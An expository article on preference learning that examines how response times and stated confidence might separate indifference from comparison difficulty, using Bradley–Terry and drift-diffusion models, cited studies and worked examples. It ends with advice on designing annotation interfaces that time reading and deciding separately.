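# Response times and stated confidence as signals for separating indifference from difficulty

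## What a choice leaves open and what times and confidence might add

Preference learning uses people's choices to estimate what they value. An online shop, an assistive robot or a company that trains a language model shows a person, called an *annotator*, two options and asks which is better. Software turns many such answers into a score for every option. The scores represent *utility*, which is how much the annotator would value an option after taking in everything relevant about it. These answers cost little to collect, but a recorded choice shows only which option won, not by what margin. To estimate the margin, some researchers also record how long the annotator took or ask how sure she is.

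Margins are hardest to recover when choices look almost random. Suppose an annotator compares two thank-you notes that differ by one adjective. She makes the choice a hundred times, far enough apart that she forgets her earlier choices, and picks the same note 60 times. She also compares two long answers to a question about moving a company's database. One answer works, but the other contains a command, two-thirds of the way down, that deletes the customer records. If she had an afternoon to test both, she would prefer the working answer by a very wide margin. But she has only a few minutes and both answers look competent, so over a hundred repetitions she also picks the working one 60 times.

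The *utility difference* is how much more a person values one option than the other, and its absolute value is the *preference strength*. The utility difference between the thank-you notes is close to zero, which is called *indifference* or a *near-tie*. The utility difference between the database answers is large, and the choices are near-random because of *difficulty*, which is anything that makes a comparison hard to carry out correctly, regardless of the size of the utility difference. In everyday English, "a hard choice" can mean either situation.

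Most preference-learning software assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of choosing an option is a logistic function of the utility difference. With Δ for the utility of the first option minus that of the second:

P(choose first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

The formula gives a probability of 50 percent at Δ = 0, about 73 percent at Δ = 1 and about 95 percent at Δ = 3. Software inverts the formula to estimate Δ from an observed proportion p, using Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)). For a 60–40 split, this gives ln(1.5), or about 0.405. The thank-you notes and the database answers both get this value because the utility difference is the only thing in the model that changes the probability.

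Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes the two cases as comparisons that are "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and proposes a model with room for both:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = η + βΔ

Here β measures how strongly the utility difference affects the choice, and η represents influences unrelated to that difference, such as a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. Bradley–Terry assumes η = 0 and the same β for every comparison. If β can vary, the same 0.405 could come from a utility difference of 0.405 at β = 1 or 4.05 at β = 0.1. Choices on that pair reveal only the product of β and the utility difference, no matter how many the annotator makes.

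Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, make ease of comparison depend on a ratio: the difference in value between two options divided by how dissimilar they are, feature by feature. Two flats that differ only in rent are easy to compare. Two flats just as far apart in overall value are harder to compare if they also differ in size, noise and commute, because the chooser has to trade the features off against each other. Difficulty in the sense used here is only the denominator, since the whole ratio also reflects preference strength. According to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), many models of this family also require difficulties to behave like distances, so that the difficulty of comparing x with y never exceeds the sum of the difficulties of comparing x with z and z with y. Without some restriction of this sort, a model could give every pair its own difficulty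 and explain any set of proportions whose majorities line up in one order.

### What the mistake costs

Underestimating a utility difference does harm once someone acts on the scores. Companies that train language models use human comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which gives each output a score that stands for its utility. They then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. Suppose annotators prefer a friendly tone 70 percent of the time, which Bradley–Terry converts to a difference of 0.847. If the two effects add, a friendlier tone raises the score by 0.847 and the command that deletes the records lowers it by 0.405. A friendly answer that deletes the records then scores higher than a less friendly one that leaves them intact, so training favors the destructive answer.

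A Bradley–Terry fit can even put the options in the wrong order. Xing constructs a case with three options, where A is better than B and B is better than C. The majority chooses the better option in every pair, but the fit still ranks B above A. For example, annotators might compare each pair 100 times and choose A over B 55 times, A over C 60 times and B over C 90 times, because C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A. When every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by total wins. B has 135 wins and A has 115, so B comes first, and more comparisons in the same proportions only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

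One way to check for this problem is to add the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Under Bradley–Terry they must sum to zero, since each is a difference between two scores. In the example they sum to about 2. Xing ran a test of this kind on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two language models, and found more of this circular pattern than sampling noise would produce. No single score per model can reproduce those votes. Uneven difficulty would explain the result, which fits Xing's account, but disagreement among the voters could also explain it.

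The opposite mistake is to assume that every even split hides a difference. A team that does this will pay experts unnecessarily to reread pairs of thank-you notes that are equally good.

### One wavering person or many decided ones

The hundred repetitions above came from one annotator. Most datasets pool answers from many people, each of whom may see a given comparison once, so a 60–40 split can arise even if nobody wavers. For example, sixty people might value option A 1 unit more than option B, while forty value B 3 units more than A. If everyone chooses accordingly, A wins 60–40, although B is worth 0.6 units more on average (1.2 − 0.6). Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these choices gives a difference of 0.405 in favor of A.

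In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) start from the problem that pooled choices alone do not determine the population's average preference. They note that even with unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit approaches the ranking of the Borda rule, a voting method that counts how many rivals an option beats but not by how much.

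Experimenters can observe inconsistency within one person directly by asking the same question again. *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability in the Diffusion Decision Model?* describes perceptual experiments in which participants saw the same stimulus twice, far apart, and did not always perform the same way. For choices based on value, Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010) had eight students rate 50 snack foods and then choose between pairs of them, about 750 times in each of two sessions. The students chose the food they had rated higher 83.2 percent of the time when they could wait until they were sure, and 75.7 percent of the time when told to hurry. They had a reason to choose well, since they had to eat what they picked on one randomly drawn trial. Some of the mismatch may come from noise in the ratings, and the foods appeared for only 20 milliseconds,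 but changed tastes do not easily explain the drop under time pressure.

A near-even split can therefore have at least three sources: indifference, difficulty and disagreement between people. Asking the same person repeatedly can expose disagreement, because someone who has decided keeps giving the same answer. It doesn't separate indifference from difficulty.

### Asking the annotator

An obvious remedy is to ask people directly. *Stated confidence* is a person's report of how sure they are that they chose the option they prefer. *Stated strength* is their report of how much better that option is, such as "slightly" or "clearly". Either can be high when the other is low, though interfaces often treat them as interchangeable. Someone who always takes the window seat may be certain of the preference but call it slight. An annotator who realizes that one of the database answers must be wrong,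 but can't tell which, might report that she is close to guessing and that the right answer is far better. Her two ratings together would show that the comparison is hard rather than close, which her choices alone could not show.

Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, give a theoretical reason to distinguish the two. They compare three measures of how hard a decision is: how random the person's choices are, how confident the person is that they chose the better option, and how much utility they can expect from deciding on the information available. In general, how two situations rank on any two of these measures does not determine how they rank on the third. Randomness and confidence depend on whether the choice is right, while expected utility also depends on how much is at stake when it is wrong. A proofreader who misses only rare, serious errors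 can be right and confident more often than one who misses many trivial errors, and still do worse overall.

They also show that the payment a person would demand to switch to the other option tracks that expected benefit, if one can measure the payment in units of utility. Their results assume that people understand the question and answer it truthfully. Ratings also can't reflect what an annotator missed. If she never noticed the destructive command, she has no reason to call the difference large or to doubt her choice.

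### A model of choices and times together

Response times have the advantage that researchers can record them without asking people anything. People already use them informally to judge each other's preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites studies, including some of bargaining games, in which observers inferred the strength of someone else's preference from how long that person took. To estimate preference strength from response times, researchers mostly use the *drift-diffusion model* (DDM), in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, which determines both the choice and its time.

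1. The annotator sees the options and takes them in. Reading, and later the physical act of clicking, make up the *non-decision time*.
2. Weighing begins with the evidence at zero, favoring neither option.
3. In each short interval of length dt, the evidence moves by u·dt plus a random amount with mean zero and variance dt. The number u is the *drift*, the average rate at which evidence accumulates towards one option. It is positive when the evidence tends to favor the first.
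4. Weighing stops when the evidence reaches +a or −a. At +a the annotator chooses the first option, at −a the second. The number a is the *boundary*, the amount of evidence she requires before choosing, and a higher boundary means more caution.
5. The time spent in steps 2 to 4 is the *decision time*. Adding the non-decision time gives the *response time*, the whole time from seeing the options to answering.

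The noise in step 3 has variance 1 per unit of time by convention. Evidence has no natural unit, so doubling the drift, the boundary and the size of the noise together would leave the choices and times exactly the same. Modelers therefore have to fix one of the three, and they usually fix the noise (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016, *Diffusion Decision Model*).

The model relates to preference through its drift, u = kΔ, where Δ is the utility difference and k is the *signal quality*, the drift produced by one unit of utility difference. Signal quality is low when a comparison is hard to evaluate. Applications to preference learning often set k to 1 everywhere, which treats drift as the utility difference itself.

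Two formulas follow:

P(choose first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au))

mean decision time = (a / u) · tanh(au), which becomes a² when u = 0

The quantity exp(−2u × evidence) starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1 for as long as the process runs. The evidence ends at either +a or −a, so P·exp(−2au) + (1 − P)·exp(2au) = 1, and solving for P gives the first formula. Evidence grows by u per time unit on average, so its mean final value, a(2P − 1), equals u times the mean decision time. Since 2P − 1 equals tanh(au), the second formula follows. When u is tiny, tanh(au) is almost au, so the mean decision time is almost a².

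With a = 1 and u = 1, exp(−2) is 0.135, so the annotator chooses the first option with probability 1/1.135, or 88.1 percent. The mean decision time is tanh(1), or 0.762 time units. Other drifts at the same boundary give:

| Drift u (a = 1) | Chooses first option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 59.9% | 0.987 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.762 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.482 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.332 |

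Without the times, only the first formula remains, which is Bradley–Terry with 2au in place of Δ. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni and colleagues, 2025) makes the same reduction, as do Echenique and colleagues. A learner that uses only choices is therefore estimating a product of drift and caution. A 60–40 split could come from an annotator with a = 1 or from a more cautious one with a = 2 and half the drift. Their mean decision times would be 0.99 and 3.95 units, so times can tell these two annotators apart even though their choice probabilities are the same.

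Response times also help when preferences are strong. As u increases from 2 to 3, the probability of choosing the preferred option rises only from 98.2 to 99.8 percent, while the mean decision time falls by almost a third. When an online shop's customers skip nearly every product, the skips look alike in the choice data, and only their speed separates mild disinterest from strong dislike.

At the other end of the table, response times are a poor way to recognize near-ties. From u = 0 to u = 0.2, the choices shift by ten percentage points but the mean time shifts by only 1.3 percent. Single decision times at u = 0 have a standard deviation of about 0.82, so an experimenter would need thousands of repetitions to detect that shift from times alone. Also, because signal quality and utility difference enter the model only as the product kΔ, the thank-you notes and the database answers can match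 in their times as well as in their choices.

Human behavior also departs from the simple model, which predicts that right and wrong answers take equally long on average. Ratcliff and colleagues report that experiments never find this. Errors are slower than correct answers when people are careful and the decision is difficult, and faster when people are hurried and the decision is easy. The fuller model accounts for both patterns by letting drift, starting point and non-decision time vary from trial to trial. People can also be slow for reasons other than weak evidence. In many tasks, older adults respond more slowly because they set higher boundaries and have longer non-decision times, with no loss of drift. Ratcliff and colleagues also confine the model to decisions that take a second or two, as opposed to prolonged deliberation such as choosing a car or a candidate. Choosing between snack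 foods is that quick, but choosing between two long technical answers is not, and whether the formulas carry over to such choices needs to be tested with data.

### From memory tests to bandits

The original theory was about memory rather than value. In *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, Ratcliff (1978) wanted to explain how people decide whether a word was on a list they had memorized. The test word is compared with each item in memory, evidence for a match accumulates with noise, and the drift equals how closely the word and the item are related. The boundaries stand for "match" and "no match". Later experiments linked the parts of the model to things an experimenter can change. *The Diffusion Decision Model*, a review by Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), reports that harder stimuli lower the quality of the evidence, while instructions to be fast or accurate change how much evidence people require.

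Milosavljevic and colleagues applied the DDM to value-based choices by making drift proportional to the difference between a student's ratings of two snacks. A seven-parameter version fitted both choices and times closely. Under time pressure, the fitted boundaries were lower and the noisiness of the drift changed. They believed theirs was the first test of the model on simple value-based choices, though researchers had already used a related model, decision field theory, to explain choices between lotteries. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) considered the DDM as a way to learn preferences from choices and times together. The DDM fitted its data better than a rival model based on counting random events.

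In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to preference-based bandits, algorithms that ask people to compare options and use earlier answers to choose the next comparison. They estimated utilities jointly from choices and decision times and were, to their knowledge, the first to use response times in bandits. Their algorithm identified the best option more reliably with times than without. However, they tested it on choices and times simulated from DDMs fitted to three human datasets, so the times followed the DDM by construction. *Simulated* response times can show that a method works if people behave like the model, but showing that it works on people requires *recorded* times, measured while they choose.

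Xing found, in data on perceptual comparisons, that response times carried information about the size of a difference that single choices did not. Such a finding is much easier to verify for perceptual tasks than for preferences between pieces of text, because perceptual tasks have a correct answer that the experimenter knows. Response times for text comparisons are also mostly unavailable, since, as Echenique and colleagues point out, the standard datasets for training language models on human preferences do not yet log them.

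## When a response time can separate a near-tie from a hard comparison

Suppose a company starts logging how long its annotators take. Before it uses the times to estimate preference strength, it needs to know what they can determine even in principle. The drift-diffusion formulas above are too narrow to settle this, because they fix the variance of the random part of the evidence at 1, and evidence can be noisier in some comparisons than in others. An annotator who skims two long answers may land on a good paragraph of one and a bad paragraph of the other, then get the opposite impression when she skims again. With noise variance s² per unit of time and drift v (still the signal quality k times the utility difference Δ), the formulas become:

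P(choose first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a / v) · tanh(av/s²)

Scaling v, a and s by the same factor still changes nothing, so two people with the same v/s and a/s will produce the same pattern of choices and response times.

An analyst can recover only those two ratios from data. The mean decision time divided by 2P − 1 equals a/v, and half the log-odds of the choices equals av/s². Multiplying them gives (a/s)², and dividing the second by the first gives (v/s)².

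### Five comparisons

In the table below, the annotator values the first option 1 unit more than the second in every case except B, where the utility difference is 0.2.

| Case | Δ | k | v | a | s² | Chooses first option | Mean decision time | v/s | a/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear and easy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.762 | 1 | 1 |
| B: near-tie | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 59.9% | 0.987 | 0.2 | 1 |
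| C: strong preference, low signal quality | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 59.9% | 0.987 | 0.2 | 1 |
| D: strong preference, noisy evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 59.9% | 0.197 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| E: as D, with more caution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 88.1% | 3.81 | 0.447 | 2.236 |

Choices and response times cannot separate B, which is like the thank-you notes, from C, which is like the database answers. Both have the same drift, boundary and noise, so they produce the same distribution of choices and decision times, and more repetitions would not help. An analyst needs other information, such as how the annotator chooses after she has had time to test both answers.

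In case D, noise pushes the evidence to a boundary quickly, and to the wrong boundary almost as often as the right one. The annotator takes a fifth as long as she does over the near-tie and picks her preferred option no more often. An analyst who assumes that k and s² are both 1 will conclude that her utility difference and her boundary are both 0.447. She will appear careless, with a weaker preference than in case A, although she cares as much about the outcome and has not lowered her boundary. The company may drop her if it removes its fastest annotators for carelessness.

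Case E shows the same annotator after she has learned to distrust the evidence and raised her boundary fivefold. She is now as accurate as in case A but takes five times as long. If an analyst ranks the five comparisons by speed, on the theory that fast answers mean strong preferences, D comes first and E comes last, although the preference is equally strong in both. Using choices and times together does better, giving E a value of 0.447, which is above the near-tie's 0.2 but still less than half the true utility difference.

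The data therefore measure preference only as kΔ/s. When k and s are the same across a group of comparisons, this quantity is proportional to the utility difference, so the analyst can say that one preference is twice as strong as another. This no longer holds when they vary between comparisons. *ResponseRank* includes a practical version of this condition: the link between response time and preference strength is most reliable within groups of similar comparisons, because annotator speed and task complexity also affect response times.

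### Evidence that near-ties are slow

Experiments mostly confirm that people take longer when the options are close. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in the working paper *Time Will Tell*, trace the finding to research on perception, where it appears even when people only have to say which of two numbers is larger. They report that Dashiell (1937) found the same pattern in choices of favorite colors, and that Chabris and colleagues (2009) found it in choices about when to receive a payoff. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, cite Moffatt (2005) and Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) as further laboratory evidence for choices based on subjective value. Outside the laboratory, they cite journal editors, who take longer over papers whose quality makes the decision close.

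These studies are less helpful for telling indifference from difficulty. Chabris and colleagues, for example, had to estimate utility differences from choices with a logit model. Like a Bradley–Terry estimate, the estimated difference is small whenever choices are nearly even, whatever the cause. Slow responses on such pairs therefore don't show that people are slow because they are indifferent. Separate ratings of each option, such as those Milosavljevic and colleagues collected for snack foods, avoid part of this problem.

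The relation can also be very weak. In an exploratory study in *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), participants took a median of 10.8 seconds to choose between two solutions to a combinatorial problem. They answered faster when the solutions differed more on three measures of complexity, but these differences explained only 0.4 percent of the variance in response times. Adding differences between participants raised this to 60.4 percent. Complexity is only a stand-in for utility, and a better measure of preference might have explained more. Still, comparing raw times across these participants would mostly have shown who was slower in general.

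Recorded times look more useful when researchers model each person separately and the options are simple. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) reanalyzed an experiment on choices between payoffs at different dates. For each person, they trained a model on 100 choices and used it to predict 40 others, with an average error rate of 6 percent. Including response times improved the predictions and raised the estimates of how much people valued future payoffs. Each option was only an amount and a date, which people can read quickly and in full, so signal quality probably varied much less between these questions than it would between pairs of long answers.

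### Inferring a preference without a model of the noise

Everything so far assumes that the DDM, or something close to it, describes how people choose. Without some assumption about noise, we cannot even tell from choices which option a person prefers on average. *Time Will Tell* illustrates this with a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery ticket with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20. The person's taste for risk varies from one occasion to the next. She takes the sure payment 60 percent of the time, and on those occasions she values it at most 0.83 units more than the ticket. On the other occasions, she values the ticket up to 2.31 units more. On average, she values the ticket about 0.05 units more, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to her choices would rank the payment first.

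In the published version, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show that response times can guard against mistakes like this one. Let p be the share of occasions on which a person chooses x over y. Let F_x(t) be the share of her x choices that take no longer than t, and F_y(t) the same for her y choices. According to their main theorem, she values x at least as much as y on average if

p · F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_y(t) for every time t.

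At every point in time, the answers given so far must include at least as many x's as y's. If they include more x's than y's at some point, the preference for x is strict.

The theorem assumes that a person's momentary utility difference varies from one occasion to the next and averages out to her true utility difference. The sign of the momentary difference determines which option she chooses, and its size determines how long she takes. Larger differences always give faster answers, and the relation between size and time has to be the same for both options. The analyst doesn't have to know the exact form of this relation or the distribution of the momentary differences.

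Under these assumptions, the answers that arrive by time t are exactly those with a momentary difference of at least some amount m. The condition therefore means that, for every m, differences of at least m in favor of x are at least as common as differences of at least m in favor of y. Adding these up over all m gives the average utility difference, which therefore cannot favor y.

In the lottery example, differences larger than 0.83 always favor the ticket. The fastest 20 percent of answers are therefore all for the ticket, although the sure payment is chosen more often overall. Neither option leads throughout, so the theorem doesn't establish which is preferred. In general, the condition must also hold for the full set of answers, so response times can confirm a majority or cast doubt on it, but they can't overturn it. Benkert and colleagues report that slightly more than 60 percent of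 the inconsistent choices in one set of recorded snack-food data met the condition.

The theorem gives the right direction for both B and C. *Time Will Tell* includes a proof that data from any DDM satisfy the condition for the truly preferred option, whether the boundaries are constant or fall over time. But the theorem gives only a direction, so it can't separate the near-tie from the strong preference.

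Difficulty can also break the assumption that momentary differences average out to the true one. Suppose an annotator never notices the command that deletes the customer records. The momentary differences will then average out to the difference between the parts she noticed. If those parts are equally good, she may choose each answer half the time and equally quickly. The theorem then implies that she is indifferent, however much she would care if she had seen the command.

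### Comparing strengths across pairs

Response times can also help rank two options that a person has never compared directly. Suppose she prefers both snack a and snack b to a reference snack z. If she chooses a over z faster than b over z, this suggests that her preference for a over z is stronger, and that she would choose a over b. Choices and response times vary from one occasion to the next, so an analyst has to decide which times to compare.

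Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work this out for the case where momentary differences are symmetric around their average. Suppose a person chooses a over z on 80 percent of occasions. The momentary difference is above its average on half of all occasions, and these produce her fastest choices of a. They make up 50/80, or 62.5 percent, of her choices of a, so the 62.5th percentile of her times for choosing a is the response time at the average difference. For a snack that she chooses 60 percent of the time, the corresponding percentile is the 83rd. Comparing mean times for the two snacks would mix up how often she chooses each one with how strongly she prefers it.

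They tested the method on choices that Clithero (2018) had recorded from 31 people. As Benkert and colleagues describe it, the method predicted each person's choices among 17 snacks using only their decisions between each of those snacks and one reference snack. About 80 percent of the predictions were correct, against about 74 percent for a conventional logit model. When a person preferred both snacks to the reference, or neither, choices alone did not imply a ranking, and comparing response times gave the right answer about 65 percent of the time. These gains come from recorded times, but the choices were quick ones between familiar foods.

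The method assumes that *a* and *b* are equally easy to compare with *z*. Suppose the relevant percentile is 2 seconds for *a* and 1.5 seconds for *b*, which suggests that *b* beats *z* by more. If comparisons of *a* with *z* take 50 percent longer at the same utility difference, the 2 seconds for *a* correspond to only 1.33 seconds for *b*, and the conclusion reverses. Benkert and colleagues propose trying a range of such adjustments and accepting a ranking only if it holds under all of them. In effect, this requires a large enough gap between the two times.

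They found that predictions based only on response times became more accurate as the gap grew, rising from about 65 percent to 100 percent. They take this as a sign that the relation between time and strength varies from pair to pair. A larger gap also suggests a larger utility difference between a and b, which would itself make the choice easier to predict. But if that were the whole explanation, predictions that followed from choices alone should also have become more accurate, and their accuracy stayed almost flat.

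Benkert and colleagues also used response times to estimate how many people truly prefer each option when a default has influenced their choices. In an online experiment on COVID-19 vaccination, one group saw a form with vaccination preselected, another saw one with no appointment preselected, and a third saw no default. The method assumes that an indifferent person follows the default and does so equally fast on both forms. From this, an analyst can solve for the indifferent person's response time and count the people on either side of it. The method predicted that 33.8 percent would decline vaccination without a default, and 33.5 percent of the third group did. Averaging the results of the two default forms would have given 32.3 percent. However, only around 200 of the roughly 600 participants were in the third group, so the standard error of the 33.5 percent is over 3 percentage points,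 far more than the gap between the two predictions.

### Hard questions with quick answers

Case C assumes that the annotator keeps the same boundary when a comparison becomes harder to evaluate. In *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, Gonçalves (2024) considers what happens if the annotator adjusts it. In this model, weighing the options has a cost per unit of time, and the person knows in advance how informative the evidence will be. She stops when the benefit of more evidence no longer justifies the cost.

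Suppose that choosing the better option is worth 1 unit more than choosing the worse one, that weighing costs 1 unit per unit of time, and that both options are equally likely to be the better one at the start. In this case, the formulas in the paper imply that she should stop when the log-odds in favor of either option reach a level L, where

L + sinh(L) = (v/s)².

She then chooses the better option with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−L)), and her mean decision time is L · tanh(L/2) / (2(v/s)²). The table gives the results for six comparisons with the same stakes, from easiest to hardest.

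| v/s | Chooses better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 5.59 | 98.2% | 0.062 |
| 3.61 | 95.3% | 0.104 |
| 2.37 | 88.1% | 0.135 |
| 1.47 | 73.1% | 0.106 |
| 1.01 | 62.2% | 0.060 |
| 0.45 | 52.5% | 0.012 |

As the evidence gets poorer, accuracy falls steadily, but response time first rises and then falls. When the evidence is clear, she finds the better option almost at once. When it is very poor, she would learn so little from weighing the options for long that she is better off guessing. A mean time of about 0.06 can therefore mean either that she is almost certain to be right or that she is doing little better than chance. Anyone who reads fast answers as strong preferences would treat the two cases alike.

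Response time also depends on ability. Gonçalves shows that people who can think with less effort always choose better, but are faster on simple problems and slower on complex ones. Similarly, students who hand in an exam early may have found it easy or given up. So an annotator who gets through difficult technical comparisons faster than her colleagues may be the least able to judge them.

In a revised version, Gonçalves (2026) states explicitly that time rises and then falls only if people observe a problem's complexity in advance and adjust to it. If their stopping rule stays the same, harder problems always take longer. Here, "the same" has to mean that a/s stays fixed, because in case D a stayed fixed while the noise increased, and the annotator became faster.

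Which prediction applies to the database answers probably depends on whether the difficulty is visible. An annotator who sees two pages of dense code may decide at a glance that careful reading is not worth it and quickly click on one of the answers. If the answers are easy to read and the only problem is one destructive command, she sees no sign that she should work differently.

### Instinct or strong preference

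Some researchers have used response times to infer how people think, as well as what they prefer. For *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning*, Rubinstein (2006) collected several thousand answers to hypothetical decision problems and games from students and lecture audiences. He suggested that choices based on an emotional response take less time than choices that require reasoning. Krajbich and colleagues (2015) criticized inferring mental processes from response times in this way.

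The DDM shows how such an inference can go wrong. Suppose an experimenter asks people to give money to a charity. Half lean towards giving, with a drift of 2, and half lean towards keeping the money, with a drift of 0.2 in that direction. Everyone has a boundary and noise variance of 1. Decisions to give take 0.63 time units on average and decisions to keep take 0.97, so generosity looks instinctive.

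The experimenter then makes the gift more expensive, which shifts everyone's drift by 1.8 towards keeping. The generous half now lean towards giving with a drift of only 0.2, while the others lean towards keeping with a drift of 2. The two average times swap, and selfishness looks instinctive instead, even though people still think in the same way and only the strength of each group's preference has changed.

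### People who do not know how close the options are

People spend the most time on near-ties, which may seem odd because a wrong choice there matters least. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues credit this observation to Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014), and suggest that people need longer to discover that they are indifferent than to recognize a clear preference. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) study such a person, who doesn't know how much either option is worth to her and can find out only with time and effort.

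Her best policy is to lower her boundary as time passes. She learns little from evidence that is balanced after a moment, but if it is still balanced after a long time, the options are probably close in value and she would gain little by weighing them further. With a falling boundary, her slower choices are also less accurate on average, and the formula for mean decision time no longer holds exactly.

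Even with a constant boundary, a slow answer is evidence of a weak drift. Suppose half of an annotator's comparisons have a drift of 2 and half have a drift of 0.2, with a = 1 and s² = 1. Of the answers she gives at 0.25 time units, 69 percent come from comparisons with the stronger drift, and 86 percent match her preference. Of the answers she gives at 2 time units, only 7 percent come from comparisons with the stronger drift, and 62 percent match her preference. If all her comparisons are equally easy to evaluate, an analyst can reasonably treat the slow ones as near-ties.

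If some comparisons are harder to evaluate, these numbers remain the same, but the weak drifts may come from low signal quality. The annotator faces the same problem as the analyst. After weighing the database answers for a minute without favoring either, she has the same kind of evidence as she would after a minute with the thank-you notes. Unless she has another reason to think the database answers are hard to judge, she should conclude that they are about equally good.

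## Recording decision times despite reading speed, fatigue and inattention

The formulas so far describe decision time, but software that times an annotator records her response time, which also includes reading and clicking. These add a fraction of a second when the options are pictures of snacks, but can take up most of the response time when the options are text. Suppose two annotators compare the same pair of answers, 400 words in total. One reads 200 words a minute and needs 120 seconds to read them, while the other reads 300 words a minute and needs 80. Both have a boundary of 1, and one time unit in the drift-diffusion model lasts 10 seconds. After reading, each annotator needs about 5 seconds to decide with a strong preference (a drift of 2) and about 10 seconds with nearly tied answers (a drift of 0.2).

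| Response time | Strong preference | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reader | 125 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Fast reader | 85 seconds | 90 seconds |

The slow reader's strong preference takes 35 seconds longer than the fast reader's near-tie, so ranking preferences by speed puts them in the wrong order. Comparing each annotator only with herself removes the 40-second gap in reading time, but not every pair will be 400 words long. For the slow reader, 17 extra words add 5 seconds, as much as the difference between a strong preference and a near-tie. Reading 4 percent more slowly than usual also adds 5 seconds.

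Reading time also distorts estimates that combine choices with response times. It makes strong preferences harder to tell apart, which is the main use of response times. With a boundary of 1, the drift equals 2P − 1 divided by the mean decision time. If an analyst divides by the slow reader's mean response time instead, drifts of 2 and 3 give estimates less than 5 percent apart, although the second drift is 50 percent larger.

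Subtracting her average reading time helps, but her reading times vary around that average. If they have a standard deviation of 12 seconds, the analyst needs about three times as many answers to estimate the mean decision time for a near-tie as precisely as he could if her reading time didn't vary. For the strong preference, he needs about 15 times as many, because those decision times vary less.

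*Preference Learning with Response Time* acknowledges that non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks, whereas researchers who work with images often treat it as constant. With its estimator, a small mistake about non-decision time has a much smaller ("second-order") effect on the estimated utilities. In the example, however, the slow reader spends 12 to 24 times as long reading as deciding, so even a mistake of a few percent in the reading time is not small compared with the decision time.

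### Timing the reading and the decision separately

The interface can avoid much of this by separating reading from deciding. The procedure below is based on the model and on problems that survey researchers have run into, and is not an established standard for comparing texts.

1. The software loads everything before it shows anything, and the clock starts when the text appears on the annotator's own screen. Otherwise a slow connection looks like a slow reader. Campbell, Mørkbak and Olsen (2018), in *The link between response time and preference, variance and processing heterogeneity*, recommend accounting for page-load times for online surveys in general.
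2. The annotator sees the question that the two answers respond to and presses a key when she has read it.
3. She sees one answer alone, presses the key, and then sees the other alone. The software decides at random which comes first. She can't choose yet.
4. Both answers appear together with the choice buttons, and a new clock starts. It stops when she first presses a button, even if she still has to confirm. If she changes her mind, the software logs the second press separately.
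5. Ratings come on the next screen and written reasons on the one after that, each with its own clock.

The time in step 4 only approximates the decision time. An annotator may start weighing the answers while she reads the second one, and if it is plainly worse, she may have decided before the buttons appear. Her time in step 4 is then about half a second, as it is for every other obvious choice. An analyst can tell that all these preferences were strong but not which was strongest. Letting her answer at any point would keep that information, but the recorded time would again mix reading and deciding. For long texts the separate clock still seems better, because even small variations in reading time can obscure the decision time.

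She may also go back and reread in step 4. To time this rereading, the interface can cover both answers and uncover one only while she points at it. Some annotators will reread less because this takes more effort, so a team should test the covered version against the plain one before relying on it. The team can measure how long the button press itself takes with a few trials in which she only has to press left or right as instructed.

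The order in step 5 keeps other work out of the recorded decision time. If an annotator first rates both answers for accuracy and tone, she does much of her weighing during the ratings and then chooses quickly, whatever she prefers. Writing an explanation first might even change her choice, since she may come to favour the answer whose faults are harder to put into words. If the interface combines direction and strength in a single scale, from "first much better" to "second much better", one click records both judgments, so the response time includes the time she took to pick a point on the scale.

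The log should also include whatever an analyst might later use to explain the times. *ResponseRank* proposes grouping comparable response times by factors such as annotator, session and text complexity. Position within the session and time since the last break help account for practice and fatigue. The software should count the words in the question and in each answer separately, and record the device, since a long answer takes more scrolling on a phone. It should also log when the annotator leaves the window. Raw timestamps are more useful than computed durations, because an analyst can't split a duration afterwards.

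The order of comparisons matters as much as the log. Each annotator should see the pairs in their own random order. If everyone sees the same order, nobody can separate the effect of a late position from the effect of the pairs themselves. Some pairs should also appear twice, once early and once late.

### Slow readers and practiced ones

Reading speed and text length change non-decision time, which shifts the fastest response times as much as the slow ones and leaves the choices the same. The shift grows with the number of words. A change in drift or boundary would also affect the choices, and would mostly change the slower response times.

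Longer answers take more time to read, but they also give the annotator more to keep in mind, which may lower signal quality, and she may skim them. If she takes longer to respond to long pairs even in step 4, she could be rereading them, or she could be finding the choice difficult.

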